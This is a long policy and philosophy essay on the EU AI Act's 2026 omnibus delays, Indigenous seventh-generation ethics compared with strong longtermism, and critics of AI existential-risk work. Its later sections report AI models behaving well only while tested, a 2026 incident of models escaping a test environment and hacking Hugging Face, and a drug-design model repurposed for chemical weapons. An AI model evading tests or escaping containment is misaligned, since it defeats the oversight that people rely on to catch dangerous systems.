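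### After the decision

A claimant is first guaranteed a say after the office has rejected her claim. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, she can demand a clear explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), the consumer federation BEUC takes credit for this right and insists that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. The Act gives her no right to a new decision, so she has to use the ordinary appeals process.

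She or any organisation can also complain to the market surveillance authority, so a claimants' union could do it for her. But authorities only have to take complaints "into account" in their work, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*. Consumer associations can sue businesses collectively for breaking the Act, but this doesn't help against a public office.

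Like the rejected tenant in Denver, the claimant sees only her own case. In Europe, unlike in Colorado, an equality body can obtain the office's documents and look for a bias against single mothers itself, but only if it has the staff and somebody alerts it.

### Rules on the models themselves

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have placed almost no duties on developers of general-purpose models, because the duties applied only to high-risk uses and a general model has no particular use. The national governments then suggested some duties, but a developer could avoid them by prohibiting high-risk uses in the model's instructions. In April 2023 the *GPAI Policy Brief* (*Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI” in the EU's AI Act*) argued against both versions.

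The signers argued that some harms originate in the model itself, so the businesses that adapt it can't fix them. For example, models had produced hate speech against minorities and repeated phone numbers and medical documents from their training data. The signers wanted rules for every stage of development, from data collection and labelling to testing. They opposed letting developers avoid responsibility with a disclaimer, which they compared to privacy notices that hardly anyone reads. They also warned against approving a model based on a few benchmarks, since a face recognition system can score well overall and still fail often on women and racial minorities.

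Sixty-three people and nine organisations signed the brief. They included Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna and the heads of the AI Now Institute, as well as Sorelle Friedler, who had co-written the White House's announcement of the Blueprint. Dan Hendrycks also signed, a month before his Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, as did David Krueger and six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the risks of advanced systems. The brief is much better evidence that the two camps can support the same rules than the vaguer FAccT statement is, because lawmakers could accept or reject each point in the brief. The camps' reasons may have differed, since the brief doesn't mention extinction.

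Developers did end up with duties that they can't disclaim. The brief deserves little of the credit, because Parliament was already considering such duties, but its signers got the principle they wanted. The Act also requires a public summary of training content, a weaker version of the disclosure that the "Stochastic Parrots" team had demanded a month earlier.

The Act falls short of the brief in other ways. The signers wanted a definition wide enough to include speech recognition and translation. The Act covers models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks, which probably excludes a speech recogniser such as Whisper. If so, Te Hiku Media could not use the rule to learn where OpenAI got its Māori recordings. Developers must document a model's energy consumption for regulators, but the coalition wanted the figures made public. The model rules do not cover the pay or conditions of the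 people who label the data.

The final Act also kept a version of the disclaimer for finished AI systems. If a firm turns a chatbot into scoring software for a benefits office, the firm becomes responsible for it, and the chatbot's maker normally has to help with documents and technical access. But the maker does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

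The computation threshold reflects worries about highly capable systems, including loss of control over them, more than it reflects the brief. A model far below the threshold of 10^25 operations can wrongly flag a single mother, and the model rules do not require its developer to look for that fault. The high-risk rules were supposed to address it.

### The omnibus of 2026

Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them took effect six days earlier. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) had proposed starting the rules when technical standards and other support were ready, but Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons for the delay. In 2021 the coalition had objected that the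 Act handed political decisions to the bodies writing those standards, and had called the bodies opaque and dominated by industry.

| Rules | Start | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | Yes, for newer models |
| Marking of synthetic media | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Yes |
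| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Listed high-risk uses, including the impact assessment | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only decisions that use listed high-risk systems, and the rules that classify those systems don't start until December 2027. A claimant who asked for an explanation under the Act today would probably not get one, though she might have a claim under data protection law. The EU was also considering changes to that law, but Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that disagreement among governments had delayed them.

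The omnibus also made smaller changes. The benefits office can paste parts of its data protection assessment into its rights assessment. Equality bodies must now request documents through the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay. A developer that decides its software is exempt from the high-risk rules still has to register it, but with less information.

Another change concerns the paradox of exposure. An organisation needs to know which applicants are Black to find out whether its software treats them worse, but European law restricts the use of such data. The 2024 Act let developers of high-risk systems use it to find and correct bias where nothing else would work. The omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use the systems and to developers of other AI, but does not require them to use it. They must delete the data once they have corrected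 the bias, and may not pass it to anyone else. These limits protect the people in the data, but also seem to prevent independent auditors from seeing it.

The new bans are the clearest feminist gain in the Act, although the omnibus that added them was meant to lighten the Act's requirements. The omnibus describes non-consensual intimate images as sexual violence, particularly against women. Nobody may sell a system intended to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, which must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Klein and D'Ignazio's consent principle shares three of these conditions. The ban also covers ordinary image generators if users can predictably and repeatedly produce such images and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. This duty to prevent harm goes further than the disclosure duties that American states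 settled for. Users break the law only if they make such images on purpose.

The omnibus left the duties on developers of general-purpose models in place, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As in the United States, rules for the largest models are in force while rules against discrimination by ordinary software are not. Europe differs in that harm-centred critics also asked for its model rules, and several of the bans they wanted already apply.

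The delay may last much longer for people already subject to high-risk software. If a private employer's hiring system is on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will never apply to it unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make such older systems comply. A benefits office that buys scoring software in November 2027 could use it on claimants for more than two and a half years before having to assess its effects on them.

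## Deciding for future generations

People who will be born in 2200 can't object when a government approves an AI project in 2026. Indigenous thinkers and longtermists both want such decisions to take future people into account. Many Indigenous accounts base this on what the living owe their ancestors and descendants, while longtermists base it on the number of people who might ever live. The two groups can give opposite advice about the same project.

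### The seventh generation

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, are a confederacy of the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga, Seneca and Tuscarora nations. In their tradition, a messenger called the Peacemaker ended the wars among the first five nations and gave them a constitution, the Great Law. The Onondaga chief Oren Lyons, in *Looking Toward the Seventh Generation* (2008), recounted that the Peacemaker told leaders sitting in council to decide "on behalf of the seventh generation coming", and not to think of themselves, their families or even their own generation. If a generation lasts 25 to 30 years, the seventh generation would be living about 175 to 210 years from now.

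In *A Voice from the Eastern Door*, the Mohawk writer Doug George-Kanentiio (2020) describes "a lawful obligation" to make sure that descendants can live in peace and freedom on clean, fertile land. Audrey Shenandoah, an Onondaga clan mother quoted in *We are responsible for seven generations*, said that leaders must not make decisions that will bring pain or suffering seven generations ahead, and that individuals "have the same mandate". Her prohibition is easier to apply, because a leader can avoid poisoning a well without knowing everything that descendants will need.

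In *Seventh Generation Sustainability*, Peter Wood of the National Association of Scholars, a conservative American group, doubts that the teaching is old. Wood searched an English text of the Great Law and found no mention of a seventh generation. The number seven appears only in an instruction that leaders' skin should be "seven spans" thick to withstand anger and criticism. Wood suspects that somebody misremembered this or made the teaching up, and that a household products company called Seventh Generation then spread it.

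Wood is right about the text. The version in the University of Groningen's *The Constitution of the Iroquois Nations around 1500* requires a new leader to keep in view the coming generations, even those "whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground", but the passage gives no number. However, the Haudenosaunee passed the law on orally, and Parker (1916), in *The Constitution of the Five Nations*, noted that they had only recently tried to write it down. Lyons recites the thick skin and the seventh generation as separate instructions in the same speech, which counts against the idea that he simply confused them, and he had put the teaching in print by 1980, before the company existed. The written law firmly supports a duty to the unborn, but the number seven rests on oral testimony, and nobody has shown how old it is.

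The wording also varies among people who accept the teaching. In PBS's *Ely Parker 1844-1865*, Lyons speaks of "the seven generations coming", which would include everyone in between. According to an article in ICT, a Native American news outlet, the Sioux scholar Vine Deloria counted three generations back, one's own and three ahead. On that count, people answer to relatives they might know, not to "some imagined futuristic peoples two hundred years down the road".

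In the English version of the Great Law, the Mohawk and Seneca leaders must agree unanimously before the Cayuga and Oneida leaders consider a question, and the Onondaga leaders then confirm the result or settle a disagreement. Women of particular families hold the leaders' titles and can have a leader removed if he neglects the people's welfare and ignores three warnings. This lets living people dismiss a leader who fails to look after their unborn relatives.

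### Genealogy and guardianship

In *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice*, the Māori philosopher Krushil Watene starts from *whakapapa* (genealogy, literally "placing in layers") rather than from a count of generations. *Whakapapa* connects people with animals, plants, rivers and land, as far back as the origin of the universe and as far forward as anyone can imagine. A Pacific saying describes people as walking backwards into the future, because they can see the past but not what is coming.

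Lyons describes the unborn as helpless. Watene thinks they also have power over the living, because future generations will decide how to remember people alive today and whether to carry on their hopes. That gives the living a reason to care about descendants they will never meet.

Watene describes *kaitiakitanga*, the guardianship that Te Hiku Media wrote into its data licence, as a set of responsibilities that Māori communities carry out with deep local knowledge. One of its tools is the *rāhui*, a temporary restriction. Communities closed fishing grounds when monitoring showed that a species needed to recover, and the tribe Te Kawerau ā Maki restricted access to the Waitākere forest to stop a disease that kills kauri trees. For lasting protection, Watene points to the 2014 law that gave legal rights to Te Urewera, a forested region. She wants governments to combine temporary global restrictions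 on harmful practices with permanent laws of this kind. Watene writes about the environment, but a *rāhui* would also suit AI because people could lift it when they had evidence of safety instead of on a preset date.

### When the catastrophe has already happened

Warnings about extinction usually place the disaster in the future. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte objects to the same habit in writing about climate change, because Indigenous peoples have already lived through ecosystem collapse, lost species, economic ruin and forced relocation. In the 19th century, for example, removal took many Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate, plants and animals were different. Whyte thinks his ancestors would regard the present as a dystopia.

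The argument also applies to AI. Existential-risk researchers fear that a more capable AI will take control, gather resources for its own purposes and ignore what people want. Many Indigenous peoples could fairly describe colonisation in the same way. If anything, their history makes the fear more credible, and it gives them a claim to be heard as people who have experienced such a takeover. But extinction, unlike colonisation, would leave no survivors to rebuild.

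Whyte would have people decide through a "counterfactual dialogue", asking how their ancestors and descendants would judge the present situation and what they would advise. The Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant. Whyte's earlier essay, *Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now* (2016), explains that Indigenous conservationists tend to protect particular plants and animals whose lives have been bound up with a community's for generations. A larger number of another species elsewhere would not replace them.

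### The argument for strong longtermism

According to Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, longtermists take seriously the idea that what people should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), defend a stronger claim. In the most important decisions, such as how to spend money meant to do good or which career to choose, the best options are those that do the most for the far future, which begins in about 100 years. Their argument has five premises:

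1. **Time does not reduce the value of a life.** Suffering in the year 3026 matters as much as suffering now. With a discount of 1% a year, a life 1,000 years away would count for about a twenty-thousandth of a present one. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount would defeat their argument.
2. **The expected number of future people is enormous.** An expected number is an average weighted by probability. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gives a simple version: if there is a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with 10 billion lives per century, the expected number is 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital beings, is 10 billion times larger.
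3. **Some actions have lasting effects.** The effects of most choices fade or become impossible to predict. Extinction would be permanent, and if humanity avoids it, it may survive for a very long time. A dictator or a machine that used superintelligent AI to take control might also keep it indefinitely.
4. **Those actions are affordable.** Greaves and MacAskill compare them with giving out mosquito nets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.
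5. **Large enough stakes create a duty.** When an enormous amount is at stake, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral rule stands in the way, people ought to choose one of the best options. This premise takes the argument from what would be best to what people must do.

### Multiplying a tiny risk by a large future

Suppose a policy cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million. With 100 trillion expected lives ahead, the calculation is:

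100,000,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 1,000,000

The policy is therefore worth as much as saving a million lives, even though it has a 99.999999% chance of making no difference. Saving a million people with mosquito nets would cost $4 billion, so on this reasoning the policy is the better choice at any lower price. Few present aims are worth that much by this measure.

Nearly all of the million lives come after the seventh generation. If 10 billion people live in each century, about 20 billion will live in the next two, and the policy would save 200 of them on average.

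Greaves and MacAskill estimate the expected lives saved per $100 for three kinds of work, using three figures for the expected number of future people:

| Spending | 100 trillion people | 10^18 people | 10^24 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

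On the smallest figure, only AI safety is more cost-effective than mosquito nets. The AI safety estimate assumes a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The field also received very little money when they wrote, so another billion probably achieves less now.

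The calculations also depend on the assumptions that a chance of saving lives is worth the number of lives multiplied by the probability, that the absence of a happy future person is a loss, and that humanity, having survived one danger, will last a very long time. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction every century, it could expect to last only about 100 centuries, and the million lives would fall to 10,000.

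The case for AI safety depends less on future people than this table suggests. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves about 80,000 lives on average under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, compared with 250,000 if it is spent on mosquito nets. But they also cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5%. At a 5% risk, the same $1 billion would save about 4 million people alive today. So critics who reject longtermism still have to answer people who think the risk is that high.

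### Two ways to judge a data centre

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company build a data centre to train a model more capable than any in use. The cooling system would take water from a river where 3,000 members of a Native nation fish.

A longtermist might begin with the model. If a year of extra safety tests would cut the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, waiting is worth a million lives on the cautious estimate. Even if the delay slowed medical research and led to 10,000 deaths, the benefit of waiting would be 100 times the loss. But waiting might also let a less careful competitor train a similar model first. If that raised the risk by one in 100 million overall, the calculation would favor approval just as strongly. The answer depends on whether waiting would raise or lower the risk overall, which nobody can measure. The loss of the fishery would hardly change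 either total.

A leader following the seventh-generation teaching would first ask whether people living there in 200 years will still have the river. According to Indigenous Corporate Training, people now generally apply the principle to energy, water and natural resources, and a data centre uses a great deal of energy and water. The chips will last a few years and the building perhaps a few decades, but a damaged river may take much longer to recover. On Shenandoah's wording, a leader who foresees that harm has to refuse the data centre, however many people elsewhere would benefit. The leader would also have to ask whether the model could cause human extinction, since that would leave no seventh generation. The leader could judge this without estimating how many people might live in a million years.

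Both approaches favour caution where a mistake would be permanent. Greaves and MacAskill think funding research, or saving money until more is known, could be better than acting at once, and Watene wants restrictions that communities can adjust as they learn. Both could support a licence for a small first stage, with limits on water use, safety tests before each larger training run and the power to shut the site down. Native nations that have adopted moratoriums on data centres have similarly kept their options open. However, a longtermist would drop this caution if delay seemed riskier than building.

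Longtermist and Haudenosaunee thinkers disagree about whose future counts. Greaves and MacAskill include anyone who might ever exist, including digital beings on other planets. The duty in the written Haudenosaunee Great Law is much narrower, covering "the unborn of the future Nation", though Lyons extends it to all life.

They also differ on what a government may trade away. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their argument would justify atrocities, and suggest that some moral rules hold almost regardless of the stakes. They don't discuss whether taking a people's river would break such a rule. If it wouldn't, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk could outweigh the loss of any fishery. On the Indigenous accounts, benefits to strangers do not cancel a duty to one's own descendants. That protects the 3,000 people, but could also block a project that would save many more lives elsewhere.

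The last difference is over who decides. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a society, or a philanthropist named Shivani, choosing with the help of estimates. Their argument doesn't require her to consult the people affected, though it doesn't forbid a vote. The development policies that the Haudenosaunee Confederacy's council adopted in 2010 define a project as "any impact or disturbance", so a data centre in its territory would count. But the written Great Law lets outsiders with an interest in a case speak in council only to answer questions. Residents of a nearby town who wanted the data centre's jobs could fairly object to that rule.

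### Objections to longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem of tiny probabilities with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves 1,000 times as many people on average, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let 1,000 people die. They consider this problem one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

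Their main reply is that the alternatives are also hard to accept, since anyone who rejects such gambles must at some point refuse a slightly smaller chance of an arbitrarily larger benefit. They add that the odds are not always tiny. By their figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, while people sensibly wear helmets against a one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. This is a good reply for governments but a much weaker one for a donor with $10,000, whose chance of preventing a catastrophe may be one in 10 billion.

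But the one in 100,000 figure is an educated guess. If the risk of an AI catastrophe and the share of that risk which $1 billion removes were both 0.001%, spending on AI safety would save fewer lives than spending the same amount on mosquito nets, even with 100 trillion people to come. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination unreasonable. The figure does seem unreasonable for the risk, but the share is much harder to estimate.

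Another objection is that longtermists neglect people alive now. Vaden Masrani complained in 2020 that strong longtermism tells people to ignore any effects within the next 100 to 1,000 years. In their 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill deny that near-term benefits are small in absolute terms, and compare only options that do no overall harm in the near future. Their reply answers the charge of indifference, but it would not help someone whose malaria programme lost its funding. The condition of no overall harm also lets gains to some people offset losses to others, so the fishing community could still lose its river.

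Some longtermists accept that the case for their view has limits. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive form is right. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether their conclusion would survive if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. A longtermist could therefore fund AI safety first and still favour mosquito nets once the most useful safety work had enough money.

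### Objections to the Indigenous accounts

The Indigenous accounts are most useful for damage that people can see coming, such as a polluted river, and much less useful for rare global disasters. Lyons had climate change in mind when he urged people to mobilise "for our own survival, as a human species", so the duty clearly covers worldwide dangers. But a government that can't afford every precaution must also decide whether to spend its next billion on protection against asteroids or pandemics. It could use Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of risk and cost to decide, without adding up trillions of future lives.

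Another difficulty, which Wood raises, is that nobody can know the distant effects of most decisions, and descendants might be grateful for economic growth that their ancestors thought reckless. This problem is worse for longtermists because they look further ahead. Greaves and MacAskill themselves imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages who overlooks the value of science and supports the violent spread of Christianity. Passing on clean water requires much less foresight, since people will almost certainly still need to drink.

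The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, seems to undermine any duty to particular descendants. Approving the data centre would change who moves to the area, who meets whom and when they have children. After several generations, different people would be living there than if the government had refused. A woman born beside a dead river could not say that the approval had made her worse off, because without it she would never have existed.

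Longtermists who add up welfare avoid this problem because they compare how well people live, whoever those people are. The Indigenous accounts can avoid it too, because the nation exists in either case and is worse off without its river. Watene also counts rivers and forests among people's relatives, and a river is the same whoever is born beside it. This reply assumes that people can have duties to a nation or a river as well as to individuals. Sceptics who reject it would still have to explain why governments should limit climate change, which, as Greaves and MacAskill point out, will mostly harm people whose identities depend on present choices.

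Outsiders also tend to merge distinct traditions into a single "Indigenous" view of the future. The Sault Tribe, a Chippewa nation in Michigan, has its own seventh-generation teaching, while the Māori concept of *whakapapa* sets no number of generations. In Soyer and Hart's interview *All decisions should be based on the ‘seventh generation’ principle*, the Shoshone leader Darren Parry recommended the principle to American legislators and credited it to the Iroquois. Crediting the source, as Parry did, is a good practice for outsiders and takes little effort.

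MacAskill was similarly careful in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), his popular book on longtermism. He quoted the Great Law on the coming generations as evidence that many cultures think concern for the future is common sense, and he attributed the seventh-generation wording to Lyons. The teaching supports the premise that future people matter but not the multiplication, and his 2021 paper with Greaves does not mention the teaching.

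## Whether the agendas cover highly capable future systems

The longtermist case for spending on AI safety assumes that a highly capable system could cause a catastrophe. Critics of existential-risk work disagree with one another about that assumption, and they hold four different positions:

- Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think such systems are a fantasy.
- Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think nobody should try to build them, because nobody can test a system without a defined task for safety.
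- Civil society participants at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 treated rules against present harms as the groundwork for dealing with later ones.
- The philosophers Seth Lazar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, think present and future dangers share causes.

Indigenous writers who propose kinship with machines fit none of these, since they ask how people and AI systems should treat each other.

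### Whether language models can reason

In a 2023 Scientific American essay, Bender and Hanna wrote that large language models have no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason". They called the idea of machines going rogue and destroying humanity a fantasy. In November 2024, Bender told students in California that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*.

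In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna extended the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system with abilities as broad as a person's. They think the hype around AI mainly helps big technology companies sell products. Their *The Myth of AGI* (2025) opened with a prediction by Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, that AGI was coming "very, very soon".

The claim that models cannot reason became untenable in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the release included a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. In some puzzles, a solution can obey nearly every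 rule, while in others no solution obeys more than a few. The proof shows that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, so a fast method is very unlikely to exist.

Chance can't explain this result, because Lean would have rejected the proof if a single step were wrong. The model also had no proof to copy, since nobody had proved the conjecture before. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The 2023 essay also objected that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI's models solve problems absent from their training data, but anyone can check this proof by running Lean.

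Bender could reply that a model which proves a theorem still understands nothing. That may be true, depending on what "understand" means, but a lack of understanding no longer shows that the model is harmless. A system that can find a new proof without understanding might also find a new way into a bank's computers. The proof doesn't show that such a system would ever act against people's wishes.

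### How Bender answers in 2026

Bender's public remarks from the first half of 2026 came before the proof and concern the companies' motives and vocabulary more than tests of what models can do. In the encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that "AI" was a marketing term from the start. John McCarthy and colleagues needed a label for a 1956 summer project that would appeal to a funder and set them apart from Norbert Wiener's field of cybernetics. According to the Tech Policy Lab, Bender told National Geographic that algorithms that become conscious and decide to kill everyone are "not the problem I'm worried about". The lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her complaint that the companies' warnings are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

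The argument for existential risk doesn't depend on machines being conscious, so the National Geographic remark doesn't address it. The history of the word "AI" is also a poor guide to where the fear came from. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) lists earlier warnings from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, Alan Turing in 1950 and Wiener in 1960. Wiener, who cautioned against giving machines purposes that don't match human intentions, was a rival of the people who coined "AI" and had no stake in their label.

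Many of Bender and Hanna's other claims don't depend on what models can do. These include claims that developers took the work of artists and writers without paying them, that people who label disturbing material are poorly paid, that management software cheats workers of wages, and that data centres use land and water. In an October 2025 interview with Gulan, Bender asked regulators to protect privacy, the environment and workers' right to organise. In a public lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) asked humanities scholars to speak up about environmental damage and exploitative labour.

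More capable models would worsen one problem the essay raises, that employers lay people off and then hire them back for less money to correct a machine's output. If the machine makes fewer mistakes, employers have less reason to hire anyone back.

Bender and Hanna's scepticism about using chatbots in health care, legal aid and teaching depends on how capable the chatbots are. It may still be right for a particular use, but somebody has to measure the current model's error rate to find out, because a judgement from 2023 is weak evidence of how that model performs.

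### Systems without a defined task

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace the effort to build AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that AGI's supporters use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability, and they end by recommending work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". The history may explain some of the supporters' attitudes, but it can't show whether a system is safe. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating ideas about AGI as more uniform than they are.

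Their engineering argument is much stronger, and it has four steps:

1. To test whether a system is safe, an engineer needs to know what people will put into it and what ought to come out.
2. A general-purpose system accepts any input and can produce any output.
3. So nobody can test it for safety.
4. Nobody should build a system that nobody can test for safety.

In her 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, Gebru compared general models to a single vehicle meant to carry one person, a hundred people and helicopters, by sea and by land. Engineers do not plan vehicles that way, she argued. For medicine, she would have a developer choose a specific problem in radiology and collect data for it, instead of promising a "superhuman doctor".

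The opening step is too strong, because testers can look for particular dangers without deciding what every good answer would be. For example, they can ask a model for help with a pathogen in thousands of ways and count how often it helps. But they can't show that no other wording would work, so tests of a general system can reveal dangers but can't rule them out.

Whether a gap in the tests is enough to forbid a system depends on the damage the system could do. A translation app that sometimes fails in unexpected ways may be worth having, because people can correct it or stop using it. The gap is far more serious if a failure could be permanent. The argument therefore gets stronger as systems become more capable, so it fits poorly with the view that highly capable systems are a fantasy.

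People who fear loss of control start from a similar premise. In *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argue that rules should address the prospect of AI systems that nobody can safely test. A capable system might detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. The test itself can also go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked the technology company Hugging Face, according to The National (2026).

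An AI system built for a well-defined task can still be dangerous. Researchers got a drug-design system to design chemical weapons by making only a small change to it. Swoboda and colleagues note that Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first catastrophic-risk bill partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models could prove as disruptive as the largest ones.

Gebru's approach would also have a drawback, since today's most useful systems are general ones. The drawback may be smaller than it seems for mathematics, where "write a proof that Lean accepts" is about as well defined as a task can be, but nobody knows whether a system trained only for that would have proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

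In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues make a milder proposal than Gebru's. They want researchers to set specific goals, pursue several approaches at once and include more disciplines and communities. This advice would do less than Gebru's to prevent loss of control, because a laboratory could follow it and still build general models.

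### Present rules as groundwork

The 2023 civil society statement published by the AI Now Institute called action on known harms "the critical groundwork" for addressing risks that may come later. The signers wrote that without the institutions, laws and powers to deal with current problems, society would be unprepared for later ones. They said safety rules had helped innovation in the car, aerospace and life science industries.

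Much of this carries over to highly capable future systems. An inspector with a legal right to examine a company's records can look for dangerous agents as well as discrimination. After the attack on Hugging Face, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House, asked for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. The 2023 signers had also asked for independent testing. Some skills don't carry over, though. An official who knows how to compare rejection rates for Black and white tenants would still have to learn how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

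Lawmakers also haven't followed the order that the signers proposed. American states kept their laws on catastrophic risk while Colorado abandoned its duty to prevent discrimination, so the rest does not depend on the supposed groundwork.

Timing is also a problem. Son told President Trump to expect AGI within his term, which ends in January 2029, according to Tech Policy Press. European authorities have until August 2030 to bring their older high-risk software into line with the AI Act. Son has an obvious interest in predicting AGI early, but if he is roughly right, it will arrive before that work is due to be finished.

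### Shared causes

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson argued that only a "sociotechnical approach", which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. Beyond the technical question of whether a model follows its instructions, they would also ask who gives the instructions and who can overrule them.

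Some people think this stretches the word "safety" too far. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Semafor in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that the "purposeful confusion of terms here is totally absurd", since preventing extinction is obviously different from making AI-generated pictures more diverse. He has a point about budgets, because a safety fund that supports everything may spend too little on the worst risks. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) offers a better approach by judging each effort to reduce harm on its merits. A funder could then rank preventing extinction first and still treat the other work as part of the same subject.

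Kasirzadeh gives the fullest account of how present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. Most writers imagine a "decisive" event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control. The philosopher Toby Ord makes such an event part of the definition, as the single moment when humanity failed. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" path, in which smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until some shock causes a permanent collapse. For example, fake videos might make voters distrust every election while automated attacks damage banks and job losses reduce tax revenue. A pandemic that the country could once have managed might then cause it to collapse.

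Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". On Kasirzadeh's view, however, the bias, surveillance and misinformation that worry Gebru could be early steps towards what worries Hinton.

The theory's weak point is its threshold for collapse. Kasirzadeh suggests that experts could look for it by studying past trends and monitoring new ones, but leaves the task to others. Without a threshold, a government can't tell which harms are bringing a collapse closer, and almost any harm could count. "Unrecoverable" is also a very hard standard to meet, since many societies have rebuilt after wars and plagues. Still, reducing fraud and surveillance would be useful even if the theory is wrong.

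### Six tools against four hazards

The agendas share a fairly small set of tools. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, finds several of them in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, where safety means narrow use of data, independent audits and action against discrimination. The table below compares six tools against four hazards. "Misuse" means deliberately using AI to hurt people, and "loss of control" means a system does serious harm that nobody wanted.

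| Tool | Discrimination | Concentrated power | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by outsiders | Strong: compares errors between groups | Weak: exposes harm but leaves ownership alone | Partial: can test for dangerous help, given access | Partial: can find bad behaviour, but a pass proves little |
| Liability | Partial: pays victims who can prove their case | Partial: makes harm costly, though rich companies can pay | Partial: gives developers a reason to block attackers | Partial for small incidents, none for extinction |
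| Consent | Partial: lets people withhold data, which may make tools less accurate for them | Strong where data are scarce, as with Māori recordings | Strong against fake intimate images, weak elsewhere | None |
| Refusal | Strong where an agency drops a system | Partial: denies companies land, data or customers | Weak: attackers use another system | Weak unless governments refuse together |
| Narrow design | Partial: makes errors easier to find | Strong if small groups can run their own tools | Partial: a narrow tool can still design a poison | Strong if every developer adopts it |
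| Rules for general-purpose models | Weak: miss small scoring software | Partial: bind the largest companies without limiting their size | Partial: require tests and protection from theft | Partial: require tests and incident reports |

The agendas are weakest on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. Building only narrow systems would help most, but only if every capable developer did so, and no critic has a plan for achieving that. Consent requirements would not help, because a system that had escaped human control could act without anyone's consent.

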